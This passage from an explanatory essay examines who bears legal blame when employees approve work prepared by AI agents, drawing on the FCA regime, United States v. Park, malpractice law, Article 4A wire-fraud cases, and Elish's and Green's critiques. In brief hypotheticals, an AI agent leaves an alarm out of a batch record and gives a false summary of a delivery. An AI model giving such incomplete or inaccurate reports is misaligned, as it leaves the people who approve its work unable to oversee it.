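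*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined how the regime would apply to AI in retail finance. It found that when a person has an approver role, authorizing actions that AI prepares, accountability stays clear but the process becomes harder to oversee. Once the AI acts by itself within limits and people only monitor it, a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. None of the firms that contributed to the review wanted to change the accountability model, but many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

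According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of the AI systems they are accountable for. It disagrees with those in the industry who consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA's position is fair if it expects managers to know what the system does, how often it fails and who would notice a failure. Few managers could explain why a language model produced a particular output, but they don't need that explanation to find out how many planted errors their approvers catch.

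In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected the FCA to publish more guidance later in the year, with examples of good and poor AI practice. The examples won't be binding, but supervisors are likely to base their questions on them.

The regime can also apply to the clerk. The law firm Doyle Clayton explains that employees of regulated firms must follow conduct rules, which include acting with due skill, care and diligence. A clerk who approved refunds without looking at them might break that rule. The clerk's defense would be stronger if the bank had allowed only ten seconds per refund.

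### United States v. Park: liability without knowledge

US food and drug law can hold an executive criminally liable for a violation they didn't know about. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In 1970, the FDA wrote to Park about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, inspectors found rodent droppings and gnawed packages in its Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972 they found contaminated food there again.

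Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that "dependable subordinates" handled sanitation. After the FDA's letter about Baltimore, he had asked the company's legal vice president about it and learned that a division vice president was already dealing with the problem. Park didn't believe he could do anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

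An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury hadn't been told to look for any wrongful act by Park. The Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. Prosecutors have to show that the officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and didn't do so, but they don't have to show that the officer knew about it. A job title alone isn't enough for a conviction, and an officer can argue that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation.

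In his dissent, Justice Potter Stewart agreed that the law could punish carelessness, but objected that the trial judge had never explained what "responsible" meant. In Stewart's view, the judge had in effect told the jury to find Park guilty if they concluded he was guilty.

The same statute covers drugs. Suppose the reviewer M. Osei approves a batch record, and the tablets turn out to be contaminated. Osei's signature wouldn't protect the head of quality or the company's president if either had the authority to fix the review process. Prosecutors could also consider charging Osei, who had the authority to reject the batch, because the Court said that more than one employee can be responsible. But if the agent had left the 3:12 a.m. alarm out of the record and Osei couldn't see the original data, Osei could argue much more convincingly than the executives who set up the review that he or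 she was powerless.

The 1970 letter about Philadelphia mattered because it showed that Park had reason to doubt the system of delegation before the Baltimore inspections. Test results could similarly show that an executive had reason to doubt a company's approvers. An executive who has seen a report that approvers catch one planted error in seven would have trouble claiming to have relied on them.

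### Doctors who approve what an AI recommends

The law expects licensed professionals, unlike Brandt, to use their own judgment. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must generally show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) describes this standard as the care, skill and judgment that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same or a similar specialty would use in similar circumstances. If a doctor approves a wrong dose that an AI proposed, the main question is whether a competent doctor would have approved it.

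The standard of care changes as medical practice changes. On a podcast hosted by Audioboom, David Simon says much depends on how many physicians have adopted a technology and whether most rely on it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice that AI could eventually redefine the standard. Doctors could then face lawsuits for ignoring an AI's correct warning and for following its bad advice. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, calls the current environment "an unstable situation".

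How a doctor uses the AI may also affect a jury's verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury. The jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once without the AI and once with it, than if the radiologist had read it only once.

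The radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions of the experiment, so the extra step reduced the blame without helping the patient. Hospitals might therefore adopt double reads because they look good in court. Evidence is mixed on whether doctors make better decisions when they judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Real jurors also hear from expert witnesses and deliberate over a whole trial, so the experiment is better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts.

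Two of the study's researchers emphasized transparency and careful documentation when doctors use AI, in an interview with AJMC (2026). An approval log could apply this by recording the doctor's own assessment before the AI's recommendation appears, and the reason for any later change.

In the second phase of Utah's refill pilot, the physician named on a renewal may never see it. A patient harmed by such a renewal would probably have to challenge the protocol that physicians set for the AI, or sue the company.

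Some newer laws make it harder for companies to blame the AI. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the injury. In the EU, new product liability rules apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product, so a patient injured by defective medical software could claim against its manufacturer. They don't cover purely financial losses like the one Brandt's company suffered.

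### Supervisors at brokerage firms

At a US brokerage, the person who approves the trades can face a penalty. Under federal securities law, the SEC can fine, suspend or bar a supervisor who failed to supervise reasonably someone who broke the rules. The supervisor has a defense if the firm had reasonable procedures, the supervisor followed them, and the supervisor had no reason to think others weren't following them.

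Suppose a supervisor approves 300 orders in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, for customers who have let the firm choose their investments. If the trades turn out to be excessive, the approval log would help prove that the supervisor hadn't carried out the review. It could also be evidence against the firm for giving one person more orders than anyone could review.

AI agents complicate supervisory liability because the SEC's power concerns the supervision of another person, and an agent isn't a person. The SEC could instead examine whether the supervisor oversaw the employee who set up the agent. FINRA could rely on its own supervision rule, which covers the firm's business more broadly.

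### When the bank's customer bears the loss

Brandt's company would probably want its money back from the bank. In the United States, that claim would fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states have adopted to govern transfers by businesses. Under Article 4A, the bank bears the loss from a fraudulent payment order unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is that the customer authorized the order. The second applies even if nobody at the company did. If the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, the customer bears the loss when:

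- the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders, and
- the bank accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's instructions.

The bank must prove these points. Even if it does, the customer can avoid the loss by proving that the thief didn't get the necessary security information from a source the customer controlled (*Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, US District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2013).

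The appeal in the same case, the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), shows how much an approval step can matter. Choice, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until their real estate purchases closed. Two of its employees could each send wires online with a password and a computer the bank recognized. BancorpSouth also offered dual control with separate logins, but Choice declined it and signed a waiver.

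In November 2009, Choice forwarded the bank a warning about email scams and asked about limiting foreign wires. The bank couldn't block only foreign wires and again recommended dual control. Jim Payne of Choice declined because one employee was often alone in the office, so dual control would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words".

A virus later gave a thief one employee's login and let the thief imitate the employee's computer. In March 2010, the thief sent $440,000 to Cyprus. Choice sued the bank and lost.

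The court acknowledged that passwords and recognized computers may no longer have been enough by 2010. But it found the bank's procedure reasonable because the bank had also offered dual control, which Choice refused in writing. The court rejected Choice's claim that it had too few staff for dual control, since one employee could enter a payment in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon.

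Choice also argued that someone at the bank should have reviewed each payment for anything unusual. The memo on this one read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that handles real estate sales. The court rejected the argument because the bank had about 400,000 checking account customers, and Choice knew that the bank's employees only routed payments that had already passed the security checks. The judges allowed that the result could differ if a payment is glaringly suspicious, and mentioned a case in which a bank allowed $5 million in overdrafts from an account that usually held nothing.

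Customers sometimes recover their losses. Krebs on Security, a website on computer crime, reports that a California escrow firm lost nearly $400,000 in 2010 and sued its bank. In 2012, the bank settled for an amount that covered the loss and the firm's legal fees.

Dual control is valuable partly because a thief needs two separate logins. A company that gives an AI agent both logins loses this protection, because anyone who takes control of the agent can enter a payment and approve it.

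Rubber-stamping wouldn't protect the customer either. If Choice had used dual control and the second employee had approved the thief's payment without looking, BancorpSouth would still have followed the procedure, and Choice would probably still have lost. The same reasoning would apply to Brandt's company, whose own agent prepared the payment and whose own employee approved it. A US bank would argue that the company had authorized the payment, and Brandt's log entry would be good evidence of that.

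### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that human operators take the blame for failures of machines they had little control over. It calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, and news coverage mostly blamed them. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in an important tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Managers had also ignored problems with clogged filters for weeks.

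In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They responded wrongly to a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this type of aircraft, but not yet on this one. American headlines focused on the pilots, although the official report also discussed training and the feedback the aircraft gave them.

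Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber probably wasn't at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

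Elish chose these famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. Elish suggests this was partly because months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer when the accidents became public. The operators also couldn't have known about the malfunction, except from patients who reported pain.

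Elish acknowledges that the article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Brandt's situation resembles Three Mile Island in one important way, because the approval screen doesn't show whether the pumps arrived. But a wrong supplier payment is unlikely to make headlines, so Brandt has more to fear from a manager who reads only the log than from the public.

### Green's critique of human oversight

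In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found little reason to believe that people can do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let the agency and the vendor shift accountability for its errors to frontline employees.

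Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. They may well have deserved it, since officers should investigate a match before making an arrest. But disciplining them didn't settle whether the department should have been using the software that way.

Green thinks agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and let the public review both before they adopt the system. Hindi (2025) quotes Green's concern that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

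Green's argument is about government, and a company doesn't need public approval to automate its invoices. But a company can adopt the part about evidence by testing its approvers with planted errors before it relies on their approvals. If they miss most of the errors, the company can change the system instead of writing a stricter approval policy.

### Can a log protect the person who approved?

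Supporters of named approvers have two good replies. The first is that people take more care when they expect to answer for their own work. The FDA's accountability requirement for electronic signatures rests on the same idea, and the laboratory study of paired monitoring gives it some support.

This works only if the employee can do a better job. Brandt could respond to the threat of dismissal by opening every invoice and delivery note. At five minutes per payment, checking all 300 would take 25 hours. If the company still wants them all approved by the end of the day, the threat won't improve the checks.

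The second reply is that a log can protect employees by recording what they were shown. Suppose the agent's summary said that the pumps had arrived, but the warehouse system had no record of them. If the log kept a copy of the screen, Brandt could show that the company's own software had supplied the false information. Without the log, a manager could claim that Brandt had seen that the record was missing and ignored it.

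To protect Brandt, the log needs more than a name and a decision. It should include:

- everything the approval screen displayed, including the agent's summary
- which documents Brandt could open, and which ones Brandt did open
- how many other requests were waiting, and any deadline for answering them
- earlier rejections and complaints, with the manager's response.

The company decides what goes into its log and who can read it. If Brandt has no right to a copy, the log may protect the company's managers better than it protects Brandt. A complete record can also count against an employee. If the screen had shown a warning about a new bank account and Brandt had approved the payment anyway, the log would be the best evidence of the mistake.

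### Who has been sanctioned so far

Court rulings and regulators' decisions give some indication of who bears formal responsibility in practice:

| Case | Formal consequence | Who bore it | People closest to the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme Markets (*Park*) | Criminal convictions | The company and its president | Warehouse staff weren't defendants in the case |
| GMAC foreclosure in Maine | Order to pay legal costs | The lender's side | The court sanctioned the lender's side, not Stephan |
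| Knight Capital, 2012 | $12 million penalty | The firm | The SEC's order imposed nothing on the technician |
| TSB, 2018 | Regulatory fines | The bank and its chief information officer | The fines didn't target junior staff |
| Punjab National Bank | Criminal charges, still undecided | Two branch officials, among others | Prosecutors accuse the two officials of taking part in the fraud |
| Detroit facial recognition | Internal discipline | The detective and the commanding officer | The same two people |
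| Uber test car, 2018 | Probation for endangerment | The safety driver | The same person |
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | $400 million fine for long-standing control weaknesses | The bank | The court ruling on the payment imposed nothing on the three approvers |
| Citigroup's London trading firm, 2022 | £61.6 million in fines | The firm | The regulators' notices imposed nothing on the trader |
| Purolea, 2026 | FDA warning letter | The company | The FDA blamed missing reviews, not a careless reviewer |
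| Uber drivers' accounts | Fine of about €825 million | The company | The fine wasn't directed at Uber's reviewers |

No regulator in these cases fined a junior employee for approving something carelessly. The Citigroup case is the clearest example, because the trader's own mistake started the incident. Similarly, the patients' lawsuit over claim denials is against Cigna, although individual doctors signed them.

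Some individuals did suffer consequences. Park and Abarca were senior managers. Prosecutors accuse the officials in Mumbai of deliberate fraud rather than inattention. The Uber driver and the Detroit detective come closest to what critics of approval logs fear, since both were using technology that failed and had a duty to check it.

The table includes little about discipline and dismissal because employers seldom announce them. A regulator's notice may omit that an employee lost a bonus or a job months earlier. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence that approval logs haven't moved regulatory penalties onto junior staff, but weak evidence about what happens to them at work.
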